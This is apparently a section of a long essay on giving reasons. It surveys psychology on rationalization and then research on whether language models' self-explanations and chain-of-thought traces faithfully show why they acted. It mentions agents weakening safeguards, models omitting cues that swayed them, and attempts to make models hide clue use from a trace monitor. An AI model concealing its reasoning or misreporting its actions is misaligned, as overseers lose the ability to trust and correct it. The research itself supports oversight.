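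Philip Tetlock's *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983) found that having to justify a verdict prevented bias toward first impressions only when people knew about it before reading the evidence. Participants read the evidence in a murder case, in varying order, and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first, while those told beforehand did not. Participants told only after reading the evidence were as biased as those who never had to explain. They had already interpreted the later evidence in light of the earlier, and an explanation could not undo that.

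A later experiment also varied the audience. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked people for their views on political issues, which some expected to defend to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to a person whose politics they did not know. People who knew the listener's politics shifted their stated opinions towards the listener's. Those who did not know thought in more complex ways and acknowledged more of the other side's case, provided that they had not already stated their opinions. If they had, they became more rigid and produced more thoughts in support of what they had said.

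Lerner and Tetlock treat thought as an internal dialogue, which helps explain these results. An employee who knows that her manager favors a supplier can save herself trouble by favoring it too. If she doesn't know what the manager thinks, she has to imagine several objections and see whether she can answer them, and sometimes she can't. Once she has signed the contract, the same objections threaten her reputation. Changing her mind would mean admitting a mistake, so she puts her effort into answering her critics instead of listening to them.

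American administrative law gets the timing about right, because officials know before they decide that the *Chenery* rule will hold them to their original reasons. Psychology experiments also mostly support the judges' emphasis on how an agency decided, though *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of those experiments, notes blind spots in this approach. The law does less well at keeping the audience's views unknown, because a lawyer who often appears before the same judges has a fair idea of what they like to read.

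Having to justify a choice can also push people towards whatever is easiest to justify. Itamar Simonson's *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989) examined shoppers' tendency to favour a product when it becomes the middle option between two extremes. This tendency was generally stronger among participants who expected to explain their choice to others, presumably because a compromise is easy to defend. Hall (2015) cites work that links accountability to more age stereotyping and to flawed performance evaluations.

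This may happen more in real workplaces than in laboratories. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) put staff from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. An official who must satisfy a minister, a budget committee and an industry is probably more like these advertisers than like a student judging a fictional murder.

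### What people know about their own reasons

All of this assumes that people can report why they decided as they did, if they want to. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson cast doubt on that in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost nearly four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

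Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked to explain a choice work out a sensible reason for it, much as a stranger would, rather than remembering its cause. In several of their studies, outsiders who heard only a description of the situation guessed the same causes that participants reported, and both groups were often wrong.

Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), object that the stocking experiment shows less than this. A shopper who examines the pairs from left to right, and prefers each new pair unless it seems worse, is choosing by quality. Position affects her choice only through the order in which she looks. If so, her answer is incomplete but not false. It would still mislead a reviewer, because it omits the factor that best predicts which pair she picks.

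People sometimes explain choices they did not make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the fifteen trials, they used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants detected no more than 26 percent of the swaps. In the remaining cases, they gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected, sometimes citing features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. The researchers found these explanations about as specific, emotional and confident as those for real choices.

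The study of preferences between strangers' faces shows that sincerity, detail and confidence are poor signs of a faithful explanation. A minister who has spent six months on a highway project should know more about why she approved it than participants knew about a trivial preference they had no reason to remember. Researchers have found comparable problems in the explanations that language models give of their own answers.

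Legal training does not remove the problem and may make it harder to see. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (2019), by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li, reports experiments in which considerations that should have had no legal weight influenced real judges' decisions, and the judges then gave respectable legal reasons for the results. Liu and Li could detect the bias because they controlled the cases and could compare decisions across versions. An appeal court sees only one version, with a competent legal argument attached, and would have to compare the outcomes of many similar cases to find the bias.

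### Why the duty still has force

A duty to give reasons has some effect even though people can rationalize this easily, mostly because giving a bad reason harms a human official or puts her at risk, however well she understands her own motives.

One effect of the duty is extra work. An official has to write the explanation, find support for it in the file and get it past her lawyers, which takes more work for a weak decision than for a strong one. Losing in court adds more work, and the Forest Service spent about three years on its new plan. The extra work is a crude incentive because it also discourages good decisions that are hard to explain, and an agency with enough staff can do it anyway. A language model can write pages of fluent justification in seconds, so the duty adds almost no work for an AI agent.

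Reputation matters because officials and reviewers meet again. The people Walker and Saywell interviewed at agencies whose cases regularly go to the same court described a continuing relationship with it, closer to partnership than to supervision. A lawyer who misleads the judges once can expect them to be more suspicious of her later briefs and her colleagues' briefs. The penalty for one false explanation is spread over many later cases and may be much larger than anything at stake in the first. This penalty deters only people who will still be there for those cases and care how they go.

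Colleagues who know the facts are a more direct threat to an official who gives a false explanation. Officials rarely decide alone. Assistants draft the memoranda and specialists supply the figures, and some of them will remember the decision differently from the published account. They can object before publication, talk to a journalist afterwards or testify. In the census case, staff emails contradicted the official explanation. But colleagues can also share an interest in the false version, as the advertising study suggests, so they are most useful as a check when at least one of them would gain from the truth.

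A false story is also hard to keep consistent, because it has to agree with all the other evidence of the decision. Suppose each independent document or witness has a one in ten chance of exposing a lie. A lie that two of them could expose would go undetected 81 percent of the time, but with ten that falls to about 35 percent (0.9^10). The liar has to remember what she told each person, and every new question may add another fact that her story must fit, while an honest official can consult her memory or her files.

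People who believe their own rationalizations escape part of this pressure. The participants who praised a photograph they had not chosen had no lie to keep track of and nothing to feel nervous about, so even a skilled cross-examiner would have learned little from watching them. But anyone who had seen the original choice could have corrected them at once.

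## Asking a model why it acted

A reviewer who wants to know why an AI agent dropped a safeguard can ask it. The agent will answer in seconds, and the answer will usually read well. How far the reviewer can rely on it depends on how a language model produces such answers.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through many layers of calculation, whose intermediate results are called activations. When a reviewer asks why the agent did something, the question goes at the end of the transcript, after the instructions, the commands the agent ran and their results. The model then writes its answer by the same process that produced the action.

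The model can infer a reason from the transcript, as an outsider could. It can also use activations from the earlier steps, so its explanation may partly reflect what caused the action. But nothing in the process ensures this, or favors the true cause over one that merely sounds likely. Those activations are unavailable if the early steps have dropped out of the transcript or a different model answers the question.

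Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, go further, arguing that models have no access to the process behind their outputs, because the same machinery produces both the answer and the explanation, and the explanation carries no information about how that machinery worked. Some experiments on introspection suggest that this claim is too strong, but it is still safer for a reviewer to assume by default that models lack this access than to assume they have it.

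### The addition example

Researchers can occasionally compare a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model used two parallel paths, one estimating roughly how large the sum was and the other working out its last digit precisely, which together gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

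Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic, which no text described. The model's answer was right and the method it described is valid, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. The model also had no reason to deceive anyone, and an agent could misreport its reasons in the same way without intending to.

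The researchers could detect the mismatch because the task was tiny. Their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, and a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. An agent's transcript can be many thousands of words long.

### Testing an explanation by prediction

The model's explanation that it carried the 1 is false, but a reader who believed it would still predict most of the model's sums correctly. A reviewer may care more about predicting the model's answers than about the calculations inside the network. Researchers therefore often test explanations for counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do in an altered case.

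*Self-CTRL* (2026) illustrates the idea with a model whose stated policy is to refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". The policy is silly, but if the model really follows it, the explanation is excellent because it lets a reader predict what the model will do. The model will refuse a historian's question about the bombing of Dresden and answer a poisoner's question about doses. Schauer observed that an official's reason covers more cases than the one it decides, and simulatability tests whether a model's reason does too.

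In the simplest version of the test, the model edits the case to change its own answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked Llama 2 whether a biology graduate was a good fit for a senior software job, and it said no. They asked for an edit of five words or fewer that would change its answer, and it replaced the biology degree with one in computer science. In a fresh session, where the earlier conversation could not influence it, the model accepted the edited résumé. That explanation passed, but many others failed. The largest Llama 2 model passed reliably with such edits on only one of the four datasets, and the best type of explanation varied from model to model. Madsen and colleagues concluded that users should not trust self-explanations in general.

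Newer models do better on this kind of test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models more often propose edits that change their own decisions. Prompting that guided the models with rationales made their edits smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less faithful. A reviewer who tells an agent what a good explanation looks like may therefore get one that seems better but is less accurate about how the agent made its decision.

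### How much self-explanations help

The most favorable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had one model, the predictor, guess how another model would answer a question, first without and then with that model's explanation of its answer to a similar question. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the normalized gain is

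(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The denominator is the share of predictions that were wrong without the explanation, so the formula gives the fraction of possible improvement that the explanation delivered. If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, the normalized gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33 percent. A rise from 90 to 95 percent is smaller in absolute terms but gives a normalized gain of 50 percent. A gain of zero means the explanation was useless for prediction, and a negative gain means it misled the predictor.

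Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on seven datasets. Most of the questions described a person by a few standard features and asked for a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon quit. They paired each question with a real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. They used 7,000 such pairs and averaged the results over five predictor models.

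Explanations from all 18 models helped predictors anticipate the models' answers. The normalized gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. With the best explanations, predictors corrected about a third of their mistakes. Part of the remaining error was unavoidable because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a normalized gain of only 77.8 percent, compared with 35.6 percent using the model's explanations.

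Gains varied widely around the average. They were 42.8 percent on the diabetes questions but only 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The researchers classed between 5 and 15 percent of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the altered case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The model answered each question separately, so its stated principle did not bind it in the second case the way a reason on file binds an official.

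This test does not isolate explanations composed after the fact, because the researchers varied whether a model gave its explanation before or after its answer. It also uses models as readers, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a model standing in for a human reader can bypass the explanation. Subtracting the accuracy the model reaches without the explanation partly corrects for this, but it does not show that a human reviewer would learn as much from the explanation.

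### What only the model could know

A sensible explanation might help predict a model's behavior no matter which model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' own explanations produced a gain of 35.9 percent, compared with 31.7 percent for the substitutes. In the other families, the models' own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points. Some of this advantage may reflect what a model wrote to itself before answering, but the Gemma 3 models, which write no such text, also had a small advantage.

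The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. The advantage was consistent but small. Explanations from a model that had not made the decision produced 88 to 95 percent of the gain. Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders came similarly close to matching the people they were describing. On questions like these, a reviewer would lose little by asking another capable model why the agent had probably acted.

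Agents' behavior is usually messier than a table of patient data. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behavior in models' responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 attempts. Few readers would have guessed from the response alone that the input names had caused the mistake.

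They then trained two small models to predict how such edits would change their own behavior and each other's, using the same kind of data for both. If models have privileged access, the one predicting itself should do better, but it did not. The team also trained models to write free-form explanations of their behavior. These explanations helped weak readers predict the behavior but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

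The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Mayne and colleagues tested much larger models without special training, on questions whose relevant features were all listed in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues looked for privileged access in models with about eight billion parameters, on behavior that had been flagged as strange. A reviewer is more likely to demand an explanation for strange behavior than for a routine judgment, so the second, less encouraging study is probably the better guide for her.

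### Do stated reasons do any work?

A more direct test is to remove the stated reason and see whether the decision changes. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with quiz questions. A model chose from candidate answers, such as films or people, each with a short profile. It then named another candidate it had ruled out and stated what that candidate's profile lacked.

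Rastogi asked Llama-3.1-8B which of two films had the director who died later. The model chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and explained that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a false sentence to that profile, giving a year of death borrowed from another film, and asked again. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. An irrelevant sentence of about the same length did not change its choice, so the stated reason seems to have affected the answer in this case.

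The missing fact rarely made such a visible difference. The main test used three small open models and about 380 usable questions. On 25 questions, the missing fact moved the model to the rejected candidate and the irrelevant sentence did not. On another seven, only the irrelevant sentence did. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it did not clearly reappear with three other models (10 against 6) or when the original three had six candidates to choose from (32 against 15).

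In the strongest result, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence to the profile of one of six candidates. The model was more likely to switch to that candidate if it had previously rejected them than if it had not mentioned them. The rejected candidate was probably the runner-up, so almost any change could tip the choice towards them. A reviewer who fixes the defect an agent complained of and sees the agent change its mind could therefore easily overestimate how much that defect mattered.

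About 32 percent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact that the model called missing. Asking also produced many more reasons that could be tested. In a pilot, models named a specific defect in a rival for 20.8 percent of questions unprompted and for 72.5 percent when asked to, but their accuracy stayed at about 68 percent. Rastogi concludes that it is "still unknown" whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

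### Justifying someone else's mistakes

Models can also write justifications for actions they had no part in. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) built a program that tracked German electricity demand and adjusted generation to match it. At each step, a language model received the program's readings, forecast and action and wrote one sentence explaining the action to a human operator.

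The researchers selected 20 wrong actions for each of three language models to explain. An action counted as wrong if demand next moved in the opposite direction and the program's own planner had ranked an opposite action higher. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20, and Gemini justified 19. They described the mistakes as, for example, caution about costs or an attempt to smooth demand. The figures they cited were correct, so an operator who checked only the numbers would have found no errors.

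These rates are weak evidence about current systems. The samples were small, the researchers did not record exactly how they chose the cases, and GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus are several generations old. The researchers also asked the model why the program "chose" the action, which implies there was a good reason, and told it to concentrate on practical implications instead of the math. Raval and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try a neutral question, such as whether the action was consistent with the readings.

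Still, asking an agent "Why did you do that?" carries the same presumption. The models here were describing another system's choices, so knowledge of the cause can't explain how good their justifications were. A reviewer should therefore not treat an equally good justification from the agent itself as a sign that it knows why it acted.

### Evidence on introspection

A model that could observe its own internal states might be able to give reasons that no outsider could construct. *Looking Inward* (2024) defines introspection in language models as access to facts about themselves that cannot be derived from their training data alone. It reports that the leading models of the time could predict features of their own behavior in hypothetical situations, and treats this as evidence of some introspection. The models struggled when the behavior involved a long output, such as a story, and an agent's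 work on a codebase is also a very long output, with hundreds of actions.

Later results are mixed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found that 21 open models' judgments about matters such as whether a sentence was grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) found that models could accurately report how much weight they had learned to give different attributes when making choices, and that training improved these reports. This is close to what a reviewer wants to know, but the models may have been recalling a fact about themselves stored during training, not observing a decision as they made it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found privileged access in leading models, but it did not carry over simply from one model or task to another.

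Other researchers add a pattern to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices. In Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the pattern represented a concept, such as text in capital letters, and models sometimes reported an injected thought and named it correctly. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time and almost never reported an injection when there was none. Even their correct reports contained doubtful details. One described the thought as overly intense, which Lindsey suspects was an embellishment prompted by the question's wording.

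Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate and meets further criteria, which *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) summarizes. The report must depend causally on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred that state by reading its own earlier output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words. The study finds support for a functional version of this last condition.

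Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models demonstrate introspection when they detect concepts injected into their activations, as in Lindsey's experiments. A model might detect only that something is unusual. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow too large would also detect many injections, and nobody would call it introspective. To test this, the researchers added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when given the option of reporting a manipulated prompt, the models could not reliably distinguish one from an injection. The researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey had used. They conclude that the evidence for introspection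 is insufficient, but they do not rule it out.

Another question is how hard these tasks are. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations while it read one of nine numbered sentences, then asked the model which sentence it was. They also trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to find the answer in the activations. For OLMo 3 32B, an open model, the probe was right 37.2 percent of the time before the model's training began, when the network's weights were still random. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the model itself did no better than chance, at 11.1 percent. By the end of its basic training, the model reached 89.6 percent.

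A network can thus clearly contain information that doesn't appear in the model's answers. When the model does report the information correctly, it may have been so easy to read that the success is weak evidence about harder cases. Identifying the cause of a decision is probably one of the harder cases, because a decision may depend on many parts of a long transcript. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed. None of these experiments shows a model reliably identifying why it took a complex action.

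### How much credit an explanation deserves

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a decision, producing a plausible rationale for it and explaining it. Wang writes about models that account for people's decisions, but the argument applies equally to their accounts of themselves. A model that predicts a decision well and gives a persuasive rationale may still fail to identify what caused the decision. It should be credited with explaining the decision only if its account passes a test that a merely persuasive rationale would fail.

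The comparison with substitute explanations is a test of this kind, and self-explanations passed it by 1.7 to 4.3 points. That is enough to reject the view that they are pure invention, but not enough to assume that a particular explanation gives the cause of a particular act. Mayne and colleagues caution that their measure is an average, that it may not provide enough assurance where safety is critical, and that they studied models with no clear incentive to misreport.

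Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people evaluate a model's self-explanations as arguments, which can bring out assumptions and alternatives even if the explanations don't reveal how the model decided. This works well for a doctor considering a diagnosis, because she can assess the evidence herself, but less well for a reviewer investigating an agent, who needs to know what happened. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

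A reviewer can get more from an explanation by treating it as a hypothesis to test. If OpenAI's agents weakened the safeguards because they took routine instructions as permission, an agent given the same task and explicitly told to leave all monitoring in place should do so. If it removes the monitoring anyway, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Even a false explanation can help the reviewer choose an experiment, but she has to rely on the experiment to learn whether the explanation was true. An agent that had something to gain from misleading her could also choose an explanation that is hard to test.

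## Reasoning traces as a record made at the time

Many models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, while working towards an answer or action. The trace becomes part of the input to whatever the model writes next, so it can affect the action, which an explanation written afterwards cannot. The operator can also store the trace, so nobody has to reconstruct the agent's reasons when a reviewer asks for them months later.

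A stored trace looks like a record of reasons made at the time of the decision. It resembles the file that the justices in *Overton Park* preferred to affidavits written afterward. It also appears to show the deliberation, which American judges usually decline to examine. Many researchers read traces as showing how the model reasoned. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

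A reasoning trace written before an action may still come after the decision. If the model's activations already favor one option when it starts writing, the trace may be a post-hoc rationalization. A reviewer needs to know whether the trace helped cause the action, whether it omits other causes, and whether she can still learn what she needs from it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence of a trace's faithfulness does not establish that a reader can use it, or vice versa.

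### The hint experiment

Most experiments have looked for omissions, which are the easiest to test. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice chemistry question and notes its answer. She then asks it again with a cue pointing to one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors (C). If the model switches to (C), the cue probably caused the switch, since nothing else in the prompt changed. She then checks whether the trace mentions the professor. If it gives only chemical reasons for (C), it has left out the probable cause of the switch.

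Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits this method to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and the models followed the cues without mentioning them. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two newer reasoning models, which developers train specifically to write long traces. Young reports that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not show that a trace is complete.

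Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases a model switched to that answer after reading a hint, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint. Overall, 69.7 percent of these traces did. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

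The acknowledgment rate depended on the type of hint. When the prompt presented the answer as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, 79.4 percent of the affected traces acknowledged it. The figure was 53.9 percent for the professor's opinion and 35.5 percent for a claim that the model itself had picked this answer in an earlier conversation. The higher rate for stolen answers is mildly reassuring for a reviewer looking for cheating, but an agent that reads too much into routine instructions is probably closer to the professor case, where fewer traces acknowledged the hint.

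DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judges applied different criteria. Neither number is a good estimate of how often an agent's trace omits a cause in ordinary work.

A model can also change its answer by chance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 hard questions twice without any clue. According to METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the model got 52 of them wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. In an experiment whose clue gives the correct answer, these chance corrections would look as if the model had used the clue without saying so. This problem affects Young's design less, because its hints point to wrong answers and its settings make a model's output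 nearly repeatable.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a different objection, that counting every omitted hint as unfaithfulness assumes a model's computation translates neatly into a step-by-step account. That may not be possible even for an honest model. This is a fair criticism of the label "unfaithful", but an incomplete account can still mislead a reviewer, as the stocking shoppers' accounts could.

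Even an incomplete trace usually contains more than the answer that follows it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched traces and answers for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted answer. Such words appeared only in the trace in 55.4 percent of cases, only in the answer in 0.5 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. The most extreme case was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which used hint words in 93 percent of its traces and in none of its 819 answers.

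Young's word search may overstate the share of traces that acknowledged a hint, because listed terms such as "consistent" and "evaluation" can turn up in reasoning that has nothing to do with one. Nobody asked the models to explain their choices either, so answers that left out the hint were not false. But the gap between traces and answers is too large and too one-sided for stray words to explain all of it, and a reviewer who receives only the final answer will miss much of what is in the trace.

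### Mentioning a cue and relying on it

These rates also depend on how researchers decide whether a trace acknowledges a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young ran three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 traces. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and classified 74.4 percent of the traces as faithful. The second also passed the traces that matched no pattern to a panel of three language models, which raised the figure to 82.6 percent. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, and classified 69.7 percent as faithful.

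The methods disagreed most on traces involving the professor's view. The patterns and panel together passed 97.3 percent of them, while Sonnet passed 53.9 percent. The combined method accepted 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted only two that the combined method rejected. Suppose a trace contains the professor's view, a plan to solve the problem independently, and then some doubtful chemistry leading to (C). A text pattern would pass it for containing the word "professor", while a stricter judge would fail it because it gives the chemistry as the reason for the answer.

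The choice of classifier can even reverse which of two models ranks higher. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models under the combined method, at 98.9 percent, and seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3 percent. If a regulation required developers to publish a faithfulness score but did not specify the test, they could choose a test that gave their model a high score.

All three classifiers were looking for a hint that the researcher had planted, an advantage that a reviewer usually lacks. Without that knowledge, it is hard to tell from the text whether a trace is faithful. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to tell faithful traces from unfaithful ones by reading them. On traces from Qwen3, its balanced accuracy ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 across five datasets, where pure guessing would score 0.5.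 A detector that they trained on the model's activations did clearly better, averaging 0.749, but it needs access to the inside of the model and still makes many mistakes.

### Traces without planted cues

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) addresses the suspicion that odd prompts produce odd traces by using ordinary factual questions with nothing planted in them. It tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions. The second question in each pair reversed the first, so the correct answer to one was yes and to the other no.

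One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each trace is passable by itself, so, as with biased judges, the problem shows only when somebody compares two versions of the case.

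Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than on the other and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. By this standard, 13.49 percent of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Giving the Claude model a much larger thinking budget made it slightly less faithful, because it invented reasons for a yes or a no on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

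The researchers do not claim to have proved that the lean came before the argument. Rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls, and so change its answer without any rationalization. But the researchers could partly detect the lean in the models' activations before the reasoning began, which is some evidence of rationalization. The low rates for reasoning models are good news, but this method catches only biases that produce contradictions. It would miss an agent that wrongly favored one supplier in every case.

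### Whether the trace produces the answer

To find out whether a trace does any work, researchers can change it and see what happens. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, took traces from an agent based on GPT-4o, reversed the logic of the first step, and had the agent continue from there. A second model scored the similarity S between the old and new answers, from 0 to 1. The sensitivity of the answer to the trace is then

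φ = 1 − S.

If the answer stays the same, φ is zero and the altered step apparently made no difference. The answer stayed the same in 92 percent of cases on general knowledge, 96 percent on science and 20 percent on mathematics. In one case, the step was altered to deny that humans cause climate change, and the agent still gave nearly the same answer as before.

Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning is theater, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The paper describes a set of 500 queries but discusses an audit of only 30 traces, too few to produce those three percentages. More importantly, the agent often noticed the planted error in a later step and corrected it. If an economist caught a false premise that somebody had slipped into her notes, her unchanged conclusion would not show that the notes were for display. The contrast with mathematics is more believable, because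 a model can recall the cause of global warming without working anything out, whereas a calculation depends on the intermediate results.

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) inserted misleading steps into the reasoning traces of six open-weight models, for example by shifting the labels of the answer options so that the old A became B. A model passed if it openly rejected the false step and kept its conclusion, or if it accepted the step and changed its conclusion to match. It failed if it continued as before without mentioning the step. The models passed between 46 and 58 percent of the time on average on hard science questions, and between 49 and 68 percent on easier factual ones. They usually did better when the inserted step was worded as a second thought than when it looked like ordinary progress.

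Xiong and colleagues also rewrote the conclusions of traces. The models frequently gave a final answer that differed from the rewritten conclusion, often because they reasoned further while composing the answer. This extra reasoning can make the answer more accurate, but it also means that a reviewer who reads the whole trace may not see where the model decided.

An agent with an excellent work record may still have unreliable traces, so it still needs such tests. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured how much each step of a trace depended on earlier material that it did not logically need, and found only a weak or inconsistent link between this kind of unfaithfulness and whether the answer was right.

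### When a task is too hard to do unwritten

METR replies that the hint experiments used hints too simple to need any reasoning. A model can take in "the answer is (A)" in a single pass through its layers, so it doesn't need to write anything about it. METR compares the trace to a scratchpad. People don't write down everything they think while doing a long multiplication, but most can't do it without writing something down. Similarly, if a harmful act requires planning, some of the plan should appear in the trace.

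To test this, METR's researchers collected math problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, then supplied clues of varying difficulty. An easy clue gave the answer outright, while a harder one might be a fake software log that showed the answer only as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. For each clue, they measured how often the model could decode it without writing anything. If it succeeded at most 1 percent of the time, they classed the clue as needing a trace.

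METR looked at 21,272 runs with clues of that kind and found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed how it had decoded the clue nor mentioned using one. This standard is relaxed, because a model can meet it while lying about where its information came from. METR gives the example of a model that claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2 and add 7. The claim about the dream is false, but the model still shows the arithmetic, so anyone who has seen the clue can tell where it came from.

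METR also tested whether a reader could use unfaithful traces. OpenAI's o3 model read the problem, the trace and the answer, and had to decide whether the model being tested had solved the problem itself or used a clue. o3 was not told whether there had been a clue. It correctly identified 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 percent of the runs that did not. It did about as well when the clue was trivial, because the models tended to ramble in ways that revealed they had used it. Professional prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their use of clues, but the detector still caught them because the resulting traces were so strange, including some written in caveman talk.

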